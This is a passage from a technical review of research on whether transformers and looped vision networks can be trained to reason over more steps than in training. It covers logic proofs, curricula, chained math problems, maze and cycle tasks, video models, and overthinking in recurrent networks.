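Most of the failures in earlier sections involved small networks trained from scratch or pre-trained models fine-tuned on solved examples. The fourth view is that the data and the training method caused these failures, and that an ordinary transformer doesn't need a loop or a restricted memory. The limits on a single forward pass don't rule out solving long problems when a model writes out its reasoning.

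This view combines two claims. The first is that a transformer can be trained to solve problems that need any number of reasoning steps, as long as some of its training problems need that many. The second is that a trained transformer can solve problems that need more steps than any it was trained on. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than the evidence for the second.

### Proofs of a chosen depth

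Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model generates several attempts at each problem, and a program marks only the final answers, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so nobody has to write out the correct steps. Training then makes the tokens in right attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely. But the usual versions compare attempts at the same problem, so if every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that problem.

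*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method on a set of artificial logic problems called ScaleLogic. The problem generator builds each proof backwards. It might start with the conclusion "Alice is fendo" and add the rule "If Alice is bralk, then Alice is fendo". To support "Alice is bralk", it adds "If Alice is morif, then Alice is bralk". When the proof reaches the chosen depth, two in this example, the generator states "Alice is morif" as a fact. Every new premise uses a new made-up word, so each conclusion has only one proof.

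Each problem has four candidate conclusions, each with its own proof. The generator breaks three of the proofs by deleting a randomly chosen fact or rule from each. In logics with "not", it sometimes reverses part of a fact or rule instead. It then adds a few irrelevant rules and shuffles everything. The model has to pick the one conclusion that still follows, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. A separate theorem prover confirmed the answers to 1,000 problems from each configuration.

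The researchers used five logics, each of which adds one kind of expression to the one before. For each logic and maximum depth D, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a pre-trained model with 4 billion parameters, on problems of every depth from 1 to D. They counted the training steps it took to reach 90% accuracy on new problems from the same range. The number of steps T closely followed a power law,

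T = a · D^γ

where a and γ are constants for each logic. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the training steps by 2^γ:

| Logic | Example of a rule | γ | Cost of doubling the depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| If–then only | If Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal | 1.05 | 2.1 times |
| Adds "and" | If Alice is a vertebrate and has fur, then Alice is a mammal | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| Adds "not" | If Alice is a mammal, then Alice is not a bird | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
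| Adds "or" | If Alice is a pet, then Alice is a cat or a dog | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
| Adds "for all" | Anyone who is a cat is a mammal | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

In the simplest logic, a proof is a path through a graph, much like the walks in the cycle task. Depth 32 took 27 training steps, depth 64 took 53, and depth 96 took 80. In the richest logic, depth 8 took 98 steps and depth 14 took 414. If that trend continued, depth 100 would take nearly 70,000. The amount of computation grows faster than the number of training steps, because deeper problems have longer texts and need longer answers. Doubling the depth takes about 2.7 times as many arithmetic operations in the simplest logic and 8.7 times as many in the richest.

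This is good evidence that training can reach greater depths and that the amount of training needed is predictable. An exponential curve, under which deeper problems would soon require impractical amounts of training, fitted worse in all five logics. A model twice the size had slightly lower exponents, and they ranked the logics in the same order. But Wang and colleagues fitted each curve to a small number of depths, mostly with one run at each, and they caution against treating the power law as a rule for arbitrarily deep problems.

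The 90% threshold is also an average over all depths up to D. A model trained to depth 14 could be perfect on the first 13 depths, guess at depth 14, and still score about 95%. That probably didn't happen, because one of the trained models scored 40% at depth 28, at least twice its maximum training depth.

The model could have earned its rewards with lucky guesses or bad reasoning, so the researchers checked the written reasoning behind 1,768 correct answers from a model trained to depth 8 in the richest logic. About 95% of the statements in that reasoning followed from the facts. In 89% of cases, the statements before the answer were enough to prove it, and the researchers note that their strict check may have missed some valid arguments that skipped steps. The model had therefore learned to construct proofs without being shown any during this training.

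### Why the longest problems are a bad place to start

How much training a model needs to reach a given depth also depends on the order of the training problems. In the logic with "and", Wang and colleagues compared three arrangements. A curriculum started with problems of up to depth 8 and added four more levels whenever the model's recent accuracy reached 70%. The standard mixture contained every depth from the start, and the third arrangement contained only problems at the maximum depth.

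| Training problems | γ | Cost of doubling the depth |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | 1.33 | 2.5 times |
| Every depth from the start | 1.70 | 3.2 times |
| Maximum depth only | 2.36 | 5.1 times |

With the curriculum, models began to write long chains of thought at roughly the same point in training, whatever the maximum depth of the problems. With the other two arrangements, this happened later for deeper problems, and accuracy also rose later. Wang and colleagues suggest that shallow problems teach the model patterns of reasoning that it can then extend.

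Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, explain mathematically why starting at the target length can fail. They consider Markovian tasks, such as the ball-swapping task. Suppose a pre-trained model gets a block of B steps right with probability 1/C. Its chance of getting a whole problem of T steps right can then be as low as

(1/C)^(T/B)

A 60-step problem contains 12 blocks of 5 steps. If the model gets each block right half the time, about one attempt in 4,096 succeeds. With eight attempts per problem, all eight would fail 99.8% of the time, so the model would learn almost nothing.

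The algorithm divides the long problem into blocks. The model guesses the state at the end of the first block until a checker confirms a guess, then starts the second block from that state. Each block takes two guesses on average, so the whole problem takes about 24 guesses instead of 4,096. Reinforcement learning on these short blocks then improves the model.

The model has to get all 12 blocks right in a row, so being right on most of them isn't enough. The algorithm therefore trains several models, each mainly on blocks that the previous ones got wrong, and combines their answers by vote. If the vote is wrong on at most one block in 48, the chance of a mistake anywhere in the 12 blocks is at most 12/48, or one in four. Further rounds of training and voting reduce this error.

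This result supports curricula, but it doesn't show that an ordinary transformer needs only better training. The checker has to confirm intermediate states as well as final answers. The theory covers only Markovian models, which excludes transformers that can attend to their whole history. The finished system solves a long problem by running a short-range model repeatedly, which makes it closer to the view that a model should learn one step and repeat it.

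Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (*h1*, 2025) tested a curriculum on an ordinary transformer. They chained school math problems so that each answer supplied a number for the next, and they rewarded the model only for the last answer. In one example, Weng earns $10 for babysitting 50 minutes at $12 an hour. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount. She has half the money, her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents, so she still needs $5. The 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter that James writes to each of two friends twice a week, so he writes 1,040 pages a year.

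The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. They compared this with three other training sets, using equal amounts of compute. The table shows the percentage of chains that each model got right:

| Training problems | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
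| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Random mixture of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum, one to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

The curriculum was clearly the best of these methods, while training only on chains of five made the model worse at them. But even with the curriculum, the model failed nine times out of ten at that length, so it hadn't really reached the depth the researchers chose. On chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in training, it scored only 2% to 4%.

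Mixing the lengths hurt performance here, while in ScaleLogic it worked fairly well. One possible reason is the amount of data, since Motwani and colleagues used 200 chains of each length and the ScaleLogic models typically had up to 100,000 different problems to train on. The form of the answer may matter too. A ScaleLogic model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, so it earns some rewards even on the deepest problems, whereas a guess at James's page count is almost certain to be wrong. That may also be why training on the deepest ScaleLogic problems alone was inefficient but still worked.

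Motwani and colleagues also analyse a simplified model of their training. In it, the number of attempts needed per update grows exponentially with chain length when training directly on the longest chains, but only linearly with a curriculum. But they assume that each additional length requires a separate skill, which training on shorter chains can't teach. The analysis therefore explains how a curriculum can reach a chosen length, but practically assumes that the trained model won't go far beyond it.

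A curriculum depends on a little extrapolation, because a model trained on chains of up to three must sometimes solve chains of four to get any reward at the next stage. Training on chains of up to three raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, before the model had seen any. So a transformer that can only solve problems slightly beyond its training range can still learn to solve much longer ones, as long as someone keeps supplying harder problems.

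### Beyond the training depth

Wang and colleagues took models trained on the richest ScaleLogic logic and tested them on deeper problems than they had seen in training. They raised the limit on answer length from about 8,000 tokens to about 33,000 so that the models had room to finish. Models trained on deeper problems stayed accurate to greater depths, but all eventually failed. For the two models trained on the deepest problems, up to depths 12 and 14, accuracy fell to about chance at roughly three times the training depth.

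The three-fold figure marks the depth at which accuracy has fallen to the level of guessing, so the useful range is much shorter. At depth 28, the 40% score was closer to the 25% expected from guessing than to the 90% threshold. Compounding errors would cause some decline, but perhaps not this much. If a model scored 80% at its training limit and made errors at a constant rate per unit of depth, it would still score about 51% at three times that depth.

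Wang and colleagues conclude that failures on long problems aren't fundamental to the transformer. Their results support this in the sense that no particular depth has proved impossible to train for, but they don't show that a trained model has learned a procedure that works at every depth. The results also fit the weak version of the shortcut view, which predicts a limit that moves outwards with the training data but never disappears. The margin beyond the training depth is at least wider than in the search experiment, where a network trained to a lookahead of 12 managed only 14.

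We can't tell from the ScaleLogic test how much of the decline comes from depth itself, because deeper problems also have longer texts. In the simplest logic, the average problem grows from 725 tokens at a maximum depth of 16 to about 3,000 at 96.

A more favourable result comes from *R-HORIZON* (2025), in which researchers linked harder math problems in a similar way. They replaced a number in each problem with the previous answer plus a constant, and counted a chain as correct only if every answer in it was right. They then trained R1-Qwen-7B, a model that already wrote long chains of thought, on different lengths of chain and tested it on chains of eight:

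| Training problems | Single test problems | Chains of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 93.6% | 11.8% |
| Single problems | 95.6% | 8.4% |
| Chains of two | 95.4% | 21.4% |
| Chains of four | 94.6% | 50.6% |
| Mixture of one to four | 96.8% | 47.8% |

This training used chains of up to four problems, and the model went from almost always failing to succeeding half the time on chains twice that length. More training on single problems improved the single-problem score but slightly lowered the score on chains, so the gain on chains didn't come from solving each problem more reliably.

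The improvement may not have come entirely from better reasoning either. The researchers found that models given several problems often stopped before answering all of them. Training on chains could teach a model to keep going and to divide its effort more sensibly, which is useful but different from learning to make longer inferences. The number of problems in a chain is also only a rough measure of depth, because four hard problems can take as many steps as eight easy ones.

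### When a larger problem means a larger search

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle called Countdown, in which the player combines a set of numbers to reach a target. Given 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one answer is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on puzzles with three or four numbers, using reinforcement learning, and tested them on five and six. The scores below are the share of puzzles for which at least one of 32 attempts was right:

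| Model size | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers | 6 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 100% | 94% | 68% | 41% |
| 3 billion | 100% | 95% | 68% | 45% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 98% | 75% | 45% |

Allowing 32 attempts is generous, and a single attempt would succeed less often. But the puzzles get harder quickly as numbers are added. Counting every order, grouping and choice of operators, there are 7,680 ways to combine four numbers and nearly 31 million for six. Solving over 40% of the six-number puzzles is a substantial achievement, but it mainly shows that the models can search a larger space, since the final expression is only two operations longer than in training.

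The shape of the solution also affected difficulty. With four numbers, an expression such as (A + B) ÷ (C + D) splits the work evenly and needs only two successive steps, because the two sums don't depend on each other. An expression such as A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) needs three, and the model must write the first division sign before the complicated part that follows. Among the smallest model's expressions with a division at the top level, 88% were right when the work was split evenly, 77% when the complicated part came first, and 61% when it came last. For the largest model, the figures were 91%, 83% and 80%. The same order of difficulty appeared with five numbers, so puzzles of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty.

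Park and colleagues also removed the pattern A ÷ B + C from the training data, along with every four-number pattern built from it. The smallest model learned to use these patterns anyway. It can therefore generalise to combinations of familiar operations that were absent from its training on the puzzle, but these combinations involve no extra depth.

### Single skills and whole tasks

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on simple operations is enough for it to solve long tasks made up of them. The tasks used data structures, which are ways of organising information in a computer. In a single-operation problem, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list 1, 2, 3 (counting from zero), which gives 1, 2, 4, 3. In a composed problem, it would then have to carry out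 further operations, such as deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, and give only the final list.

One copy of Qwen3-4B was trained on single operations and another on composed problems, for the same number of training steps. Training on single operations gave only marginal gains on composed problems when every operation was an insertion, and little or no gain when insertions and deletions were mixed at random. Training on composed problems improved performance on them and usually did about as well on single operations as training on those alone. Two models from other families showed the same pattern on the mixed operations.

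The composed training problems had 5 to 10 operations, and the tests had up to 30. Training on whole tasks improved accuracy on problems with more than 10 operations, but accuracy still fell as the problems grew. It fell especially sharply on a task where the model had to compute several branches separately and then merge them, even though the individual operations were easy.

To explain the difference, He and colleagues prove a limit on how often a model that trained on single operations can fail at a composed task:

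P(failure) ≤ C · ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on the single operations in its training data, and C measures how well those operations cover the situations that arise in the whole task. C is at least the number of steps. Even with ideal coverage, a 1% error rate and 30 steps, the formula guarantees only that the model fails no more than 30% of the time. If the task often produces situations that are rare in training, C is larger and the guarantee is weaker. Conversely, if an early mistake can't be undone, a model that usually completes the whole task must usually get the first operation right.

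The training method also mattered. On the mixed operations, He and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy solutions with every step written out. The fine-tuned model did well within the training range but much worse on larger problems, while the model trained by reinforcement learning held up better. This fits *Faith and Fate*, where GPT-3 learned to copy worked solutions and failed just outside their range.

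Wang and colleagues found that training a model to copy correct proofs can also make it worse at other subjects. After fine-tuning on such proofs, their model solved 97% of new ScaleLogic problems within the training range, but its average score on eight math and science tests fell from 49% to 24%. Reinforcement learning on the same logic problems raised that average to 56%, and using deeper problems raised it to 60%. Rewarding answers at random, or only for having the right format, produced no such gain, so the improvement depended on rewarding correct answers.

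He and colleagues' results may be compatible with the view that a model should learn one step and repeat it, because their training differed from that of the inductive scratchpad. The single steps used to train the inductive scratchpad came from complete solutions, so they covered the states that a long problem produces. The format also presented every step to the model as if it were the first. He and colleagues trained their model on single operations, but it then had to string many of them together in one answer, which its training had not included. They didn't test a program that calls the model once for each operation and passes the result to the next call. If accuracy stayed high in that test, it would suggest that the model can already perform the steps and lacks only the ability to chain them.

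## Where the gain comes from in image tasks

When a model with an inductive scratchpad solves longer problems, the gain could come from the intermediate supervision, the Markovian structure or the adaptive compute. These causes are easier to separate in image tasks, because the path through a maze can get longer while the picture stays the same size, so longer problems don't introduce unfamiliar positions.

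Lotfi and colleagues at Apple built an image version of the scratchpad, called the chain of sketch, and then removed parts of it one at a time.

### Tasks where a few patches give nothing away

The researchers used vision transformers, which cut a picture into small squares called patches and treat each patch as a token. In ordinary photo recognition, a single patch can be a strong clue, for example if it contains a cat's whiskers. They wanted tasks without such clues.

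The cycles task is a drawing of the text version, with lines joining dots into one loop or two. The strings task replaces the lines with smooth curves and hides the dots, leaving one or two tangled closed strings. In the maze tasks, one rectangular and one circular, the network must decide whether a route joins a blue cell to a red one.

The pointer task uses a 7×7 grid. A handwritten digit in the corner selects one of the six rows below it, and each row contains small photos of planes and cars. The network must decide whether the type of vehicle in the selected row's first photo appears an odd or even number of times in that row. If the row is plane, car, plane, plane, the answer is odd, because there are three planes. If any one photo is hidden, odd and even are equally likely.

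The answer is similarly hard to find in the mazes. The researchers start with a maze in which exactly one route joins any two cells, then add a wall that splits it into two regions. If that wall blocks the route from blue to red, the answer is no. A few patches show many walls, but not which one splits the maze.

Lotfi and colleagues adapt the globality degree to images by counting patches instead of tokens and setting a threshold, α, for how much information the patches must give about the answer. They expect learning difficulty to grow roughly as n^k / α, where n is the number of patches and k is the globality degree. The image version leaves out the histogram because large patches usually fit together in only one way, so a list of them would reveal the whole image.

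Two experiments support the idea. In the first, the researchers hid random patches of each image from a pre-trained network during training and testing. The network still classified ordinary photos well with 90% of the patches hidden, but it couldn't learn the 12-node cycles task with 30% hidden. In the second, they kept the pictures from the pointer task but changed the question to whether the first vehicle is in the majority. A network that had failed to learn the odd-or-even question learned this one, although both answers depend on every photo in the row. Seeing even one photo shifts the odds of the majority answer, but not of the odd-or-even answer.

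### Four models

In each task, the finished sketch colours in everything that a person would trace with a pen. For a maze, that is every cell the search reaches from the blue one. The four models differ in how much of this sketching they do:

| Model | What it learns to produce | Passes through the network |
|---|---|---|
| No sketch | The answer | One |
| Single-frame | The answer and the finished sketch | One |
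| Multi-frame | The answer and every stage of the sketch, all at once | One |
| Inductive | The next stage, the answer and a halt signal | One per stage |

The inductive model repeats a single step,

(f[k+1], y[k+1], h[k+1]) = M(f[k])

where f[0] is the original picture, f[k] is the sketch after k steps, y is the current answer and h says whether to stop. The process is Markovian because M receives only the latest frame. In the maze and cycles tasks the colouring goes on top of the picture, so each frame contains both the question and the progress so far. When h signals a stop, or the model reaches an upper limit on steps, the latest y is its answer.

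In a maze, each new frame extends the colouring by up to 10 cells. In the cycles task, the first frame colours the rightmost node and each later frame colours the next node in each direction. A 12-node graph therefore takes 7 frames if it is one loop and 4 if it is two loops. A 24-node graph takes 13 frames for one loop and 7 for two.

The model has to redraw the picture at every step, and a line can come out slightly blurred, so that the next step starts from a picture unlike any in the training data. Text doesn't have this problem because a token is either right or wrong. The usual training method, teacher forcing, always gives the model perfect frames. Lotfi and colleagues instead give it a perfect frame, let it draw the next one, and feed that drawing back in to get the frame after. They compare both drawings with the correct ones. Half of the training inputs are therefore the model's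 own imperfect drawings, and training takes twice as long.

The network is also trained to give the final answer at every step, including steps too early for it to have worked the answer out. Chen's looped network learned to guess when trained this way. Here the practice seems to do no harm, probably because these tasks provide so little to base a guess on.

### What the models learned

Without a sketch, networks of every size, from 22 million to 632 million parameters, stayed at chance on every task, even with a million training pictures per task. Single-frame models learned every task except strings with 20 anchor points, if the network was large enough. Inductive models succeeded with smaller networks. On circular mazes, the smallest inductive model scored more than 30 percentage points higher than the smallest single-frame model.

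A single finished sketch helps a lot, even though the network still has to do all the work in one pass. The researchers looked at its drawings during training and found that it first learned to colour the rightmost dot, then that dot's two neighbours, and then roughly two more dots at a time. Each part it learns makes the next part easy to find. In a known mathematical parallel, learning the product x₁x₂…x_k of k unknown bits (each +1 or −1) out of n takes time that grows roughly as n^k. Learning the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂…x_k takes time roughly proportional to n, because a network that has found x₁ only has to look for x₂.

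All of this concerns problems of the training difficulty. On harder ones, the two kinds of model came apart:

| Task | Single-frame, ID | Single-frame, OOD | Inductive, ID | Inductive, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular maze | 100% | 54.4% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Circular maze | 100% | 63.0% | 99.98% | 96.9% |
| Pointer task | 100% | 48.6% | 99.5% | 82.2% |

The most convincing result is on the rectangular maze. The training and test grids were the same size, but the blue and red cells were 10 to 30 cells apart in training and nearly as far apart as each maze allowed in testing. A solvable training maze therefore never took more than three frames. The test mazes also had a larger region to search, which is hard to avoid with longer paths. A model that had only learned to colour cells near the start would fail on the test mazes, and the single-frame model was close to chance.

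The pointer result is weaker than it looks. Training used two, three or four photos per row and the test used five, so the model needed only one extra step, yet its error rate rose from 0.5% to nearly 18%. The fifth photo presumably sits in a column that was always blank in training. If so, part of the increase comes from the unfamiliar layout, as with the crowded parity strings in the text experiments.

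### Taking the inductive model apart

The ablation uses the cycles task. Every model trained on 12-node graphs, and the OOD score is an average over larger ones:

| Model | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive, complete | 100.0% | 88.2% |
| Inductive, teacher forcing only | 99.9% | 85.2% |
| Inductive, fixed number of steps | 99.9% | 80.9% |
| Multi-frame | 100.0% | 64.8% |
| Single-frame | 100.0% | 64.8% |

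The multi-frame model trains on the same frames as the inductive model, but it did no better on larger graphs than the single-frame model, which saw only the finished sketch. So more detailed supervision alone did not improve extrapolation. It did help with learning, because the single-frame model succeeded only with the largest network, while the multi-frame model also succeeded with the two middle sizes. Without a sketch, no model learned the task. The ablation doesn't include an inductive model trained without frames, so it doesn't show whether the repeated step would extrapolate without that supervision.

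About two-thirds of the total gain of 23.4 points comes from the model's structure, since the inductive model beat the multi-frame one by 16.1 points even with a fixed number of steps. The two models differ in more than the Markovian property, which the researchers credit for this difference. The inductive model reuses one step, runs the network many times instead of once, and can draw any number of frames, while the multi-frame model has a fixed set of outputs. Without a control model that draws one frame at a time with all its earlier frames still in view, the 16.1 points can only be credited to step-by-step repetition as a whole, and how much comes from forgetting the history is unknown.

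The remaining possible source of the gain is adaptive compute. The fixed-step version runs many steps on every picture, so it has to learn to leave a finished sketch unchanged. It has plenty of compute for the larger graphs and lacks only the ability to stop. Learned halting scored 7.3 points higher. This gain might come from matching the compute to the problem, or just from avoiding unnecessary redraws, each of which could degrade the picture. Training also shows the model which frame is the last, which helps it learn when to stop.

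Training on imperfect frames added another 3.0 points. These figures can't be added together because each comes from removing a single part from the complete model. They also depend on network size. Lotfi and colleagues report that the gap between inductive and single-frame models seemed to narrow with a much larger network. Larger cycles also have more dots and lines in the same space, so this test increases both the number of steps and the crowding of the picture. The same ablation on the rectangular mazes would have been a cleaner test of extra steps.

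### Recurrent networks that never saw a sketch

In the earlier *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels*, Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues (2023) trained networks only on final answers, which fills part of the gap on supervision. One task, PathFinder, was to decide whether two dots lie at the ends of the same dashed curve, with other curves as distractions. The curves had 9, 14 or 18 segments in training and 21 or 24 in the harder tests. The other task was to mark the route through a maze. The mazes were 9×9 and 15×15 in training and 19×19 and 25×25 in the tests.

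Their networks are convolutional, like the earlier maze solvers, and use input injection. After each step, the network produces a halting score between 0 and 1, and it stops when the scores add up to almost 1. It then computes its answer from an average of the states so far, weighted by their scores.

| Network and stopping rule | 21 segments | 24 segments | 19×19 mazes | 25×25 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
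| LocRNN, learned halting | 92.9% | 85.8% | 86.8% | 50.0% |
| ConvGRU, learned halting | 82.6% | 74.1% | 75.1% | 46.9% |
| Looped ResNet, learned halting | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| hConvGRU, same steps as in training | 64.2% | 58.4% | 16.2% | 5.3% |
| hConvGRU, stops when its state settles | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.3% | 21.4% |

Chance is 50% on the curves and 0% on the mazes, where every pixel has to be right. LocRNN, whose design follows a model of how the visual cortex traces contours, did well on both tasks. Images of its activity suggest that it traces the curve from both dots at once and checks whether the traces meet. So a network can learn a step that works on somewhat harder pictures without being shown the intermediate stages.

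The looped ResNet had the same halting mechanism but couldn't learn even the training problems. Its score therefore doesn't measure extrapolation, but its failure does show that a loop with a halting rule isn't enough. The networks that worked have gates, as Chen's does.

It's harder to say what the halting contributed. LocRNN did use more steps on longer curves, typically four to six for 9 segments and up to nine for 24. But the alternatives to learned halting in the table use a different network, hConvGRU, and only one of its three runs learned PathFinder. Letting hConvGRU run until its state settled tripled its score on 19×19 mazes but sharply lowered it on the curves. The larger mazes also came as larger images, so they test image size as well as the number of steps.

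### Multimodal models in 2026

Results from general-purpose models that accept images are harder to interpret. Nobody outside the companies that train them knows which mazes were in the training data, so their scores can't be sorted into ID and OOD. The models have improved, though. Lotfi and colleagues found that GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini performed at chance on 10-node cycles and 6×6 mazes. In *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6.1 found a way out of 89.3% of mazes from an image, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 97.8%. These mazes were small, 6 to 10 cells wide, with shortest paths of 2 to 17 moves.

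Showing the models a fresh picture after every three moves raised those scores to 99.6% and 100%. The effect was larger in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, where GPT-6.1 went from 61.8% to 81.3% and Gemini from 82.2% to 87.1%. GPT-6.1 is also worse than Gemini at tracking positions over many moves, so it has more to gain from seeing the current state. The fresh pictures resemble the inductive model's frames, except that the game program draws them and never makes a mistake.

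Many failures on image tasks have little to do with the number of steps. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open model, solved 13.8% of mazes from images and 48.9% from a text version of the same grids. Zhang and colleagues then trained only its vision component to read Sokoban boards, without training it to solve anything. Its score on maze images rose to 67.1%, and on the longest mazes it rose from 8% to 51%. Much of the trouble had been miscounting rows and columns, although a plot of the model's original accuracy against path length would have looked like a failure of long reasoning. Similarly, the model in *LatentUM* (2026) solved 97% of 6×6 mazes when they were in colour and 12% when they were in greyscale.

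Good scores can also mislead about how a model solves an image task. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, found that GPT-5.5 solved 15 of 100 mazes without extended reasoning and 96 with it. Where the models' working was visible, they copied the maze into a text grid and then tried out routes in words, even when the prompt told them not to. Extra compute clearly helped, but the models used it to search through text. On ten 20×20 mazes, GPT-5.5 got four right, and three of those four had no route. Two of its failures ran into a limit of 8,192 output tokens, so the low score was partly due to the test setup.

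Asking a general model to sketch its own intermediate stages has worked badly so far. *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Zhu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tested models that can both interpret and draw images. Each model chose a move, drew the resulting board, and continued from its drawing. One of them, Show-o2, solved 56.6% of easy parking puzzles this way, and none when it reasoned in text. But the procedure fixed the number of steps at the length of the shortest solution. Show-o2's score fell to zero when it had to judge for itself how many steps remained, so the gain came mostly from being told when to stop.

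Even when Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a correct picture after every move, it scored 0% on hard mazes, compared with 74% using text reasoning. The procedure is strict because it allows no detours, but the model may also never have been trained to work this way, whereas the chain-of-sketch networks had a million training examples with sketches. Even with training, drawn images may not be essential. *Scaffolding Minds* (2026) reports that a model that kept its intermediate visual states as hidden vectors beat image-generating methods by 10.7 points on a grid-navigation task.

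### Video models and longer paths

Video generators produce a sequence of frames, so they can present a maze solution as a clip of a character walking to the exit. In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) tested the generator Wan2.2-14B on grids where an elf has to reach a gift without falling into a lake. Success fell sharply as paths got longer (a correlation of −0.81 on 8×8 grids) but hardly depended on the number of lakes. The model was reliable up to about nine steps and nearly always failed at 13 or more. On long paths, it sometimes moved the gift closer to the elf or added a second elf next to the gift.

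The researchers suspected that the clips were too short to show the whole path. Without retraining the model, they took a late frame from a promising clip, used it as the first frame of a new one, and repeated this up to three times. The model generated each new clip from that frame alone. On paths of 10 to 13 steps, success rose from 16.4% to 67.3%. On longer paths it rose only from 2.4% to 14.6%, which the researchers attributed to errors accumulating from clip to clip.

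Extra compute and a checking program both contributed to this gain, but intermediate supervision did not. Chaining used up to three times as much compute, and the checking program, which had the lakes' locations, chose which frame to restart from. More compute without restarting would probably not have been enough, because on the hardest mazes none of the candidate clips contained a full solution.

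Better training can also help models solve harder problems than those they trained on. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained a video model with reinforcement learning on easy mazes only, and the model reached 68.4% precision on hard irregular mazes, compared with 5.8% for the baseline. These figures aren't success rates, because precision gives credit for partly correct paths.

*LoopFit* (2026) tests the longest paths. It adds a loop to a pre-trained image generator and has it draw the whole route. The looped model solved all 100 mazes in a standard set, where the median path has 202 moves, and 94 of 100 in a harder set of the same grid size, where the median is 609. Four competing methods solved 85, 80, 7 and 1 of the harder mazes. A loop evidently works well on long paths, but this particular design accounts for at most nine percentage points, since the best competing method solved 85 mazes.

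Long routes remain difficult for models that have to act one move at a time. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), versions of Claude, Kimi and Qwen together solved 6 of 150 maze episodes. None of the six needed more than 45 actions, and none contained a switch, a gate or a distracting object. In the median episode, the model never got closer than about 47 actions from the goal.

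## Whether more iterations keep helping

Many looped networks overthink, which means they reach a right answer and then lose it when they run for too long. Kohli and colleagues saw this with long chains of facts. It can happen because the network loses information about the question, or because small errors in its state grow from one loop to the next. One very large loop count therefore won't suit every problem, and the number of loops has to be chosen.

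### Re-feeding the question

In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), Bansal, Emam and colleagues named the problem and found two changes that greatly reduced it. They tested convolutional networks like those of Schwarzschild and colleagues on the same parity, maze and chess tasks.

The first change, called recall, feeds the question back into the network at every loop (input injection). Without it, the state is the network's only record of the maze, so if the state loses detail about a wall at loop 10, the network may never recover it.

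The second change, progressive training, teaches the network to improve a partial answer at any loop and discourages it from learning what to do at a particular loop number. The network first runs for a random number of loops, n. It then runs for another random number of loops, k, starting from the resulting state, and training ignores how the network reached that state. The loss compares the final answer with the solution. The total, n + k, never exceeds 30.

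All the maze networks were trained on 9×9 mazes. On 59×59 mazes, networks with both changes solved about 97%, those with recall alone solved 83%, and those without recall failed. With 2,000 loops, a network with both changes solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201×201, and its solutions to 20 of the other 26 had only one wrong pixel. The researchers also show examples of 801×801 mazes that their network solved in 20,000 loops.

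On parity, networks trained on 32-bit strings got over 97% of 512-bit strings right after about 200 loops. Recall alone gave the same accuracy but took about twice as many loops. When the researchers always set n to zero, accuracy fell to about 90%. In a preliminary test, networks trained with a loss that penalised slow answers did worse still, getting 72% of the 512-bit strings right and solving none of the 59×59 mazes.

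For both tasks, accuracy stayed level once the network had finished, so running it longer did no harm. On chess, recall and progressive training together raised accuracy by only about four points and kept it steady, while accuracy fell in the other looped networks after about 70 loops. Chess is also the only one of the three tasks in which harder problems aren't larger, so the strongest results come from tests that increase input size along with the number of steps.

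Bansal and colleagues then interfered with networks that had already solved a maze. After 50 loops, they replaced the whole state with zeros, and the network solved the maze again. They also combined the state from one maze with the picture of another, and the networks with recall solved the maze in the picture.

### Loops that settle

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, call this property path independence. A loop is path independent if, for a given question, it ends in the same state (or the same repeating cycle of states) wherever it starts. They illustrate it with two simple rules:

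x ← (x + 1) / 2

x ← x + 1

Starting from 9, the first rule gives 5, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on towards 1. Starting from −7, it gives −3, −1, 0, 0.5 and also approaches 1. Extra loops only bring the result closer to 1. The second rule never settles on a value, and its result depends on both the starting point and the number of loops.

To measure a network's path independence, the researchers ran it on a question until its state settled, then ran it again on the same question, starting from the state it had reached on a different one. They compared the directions of the two final states, and a score of 1 meant the directions matched exactly. Networks with higher scores did better on harder problems when they ran for far more loops than in training.

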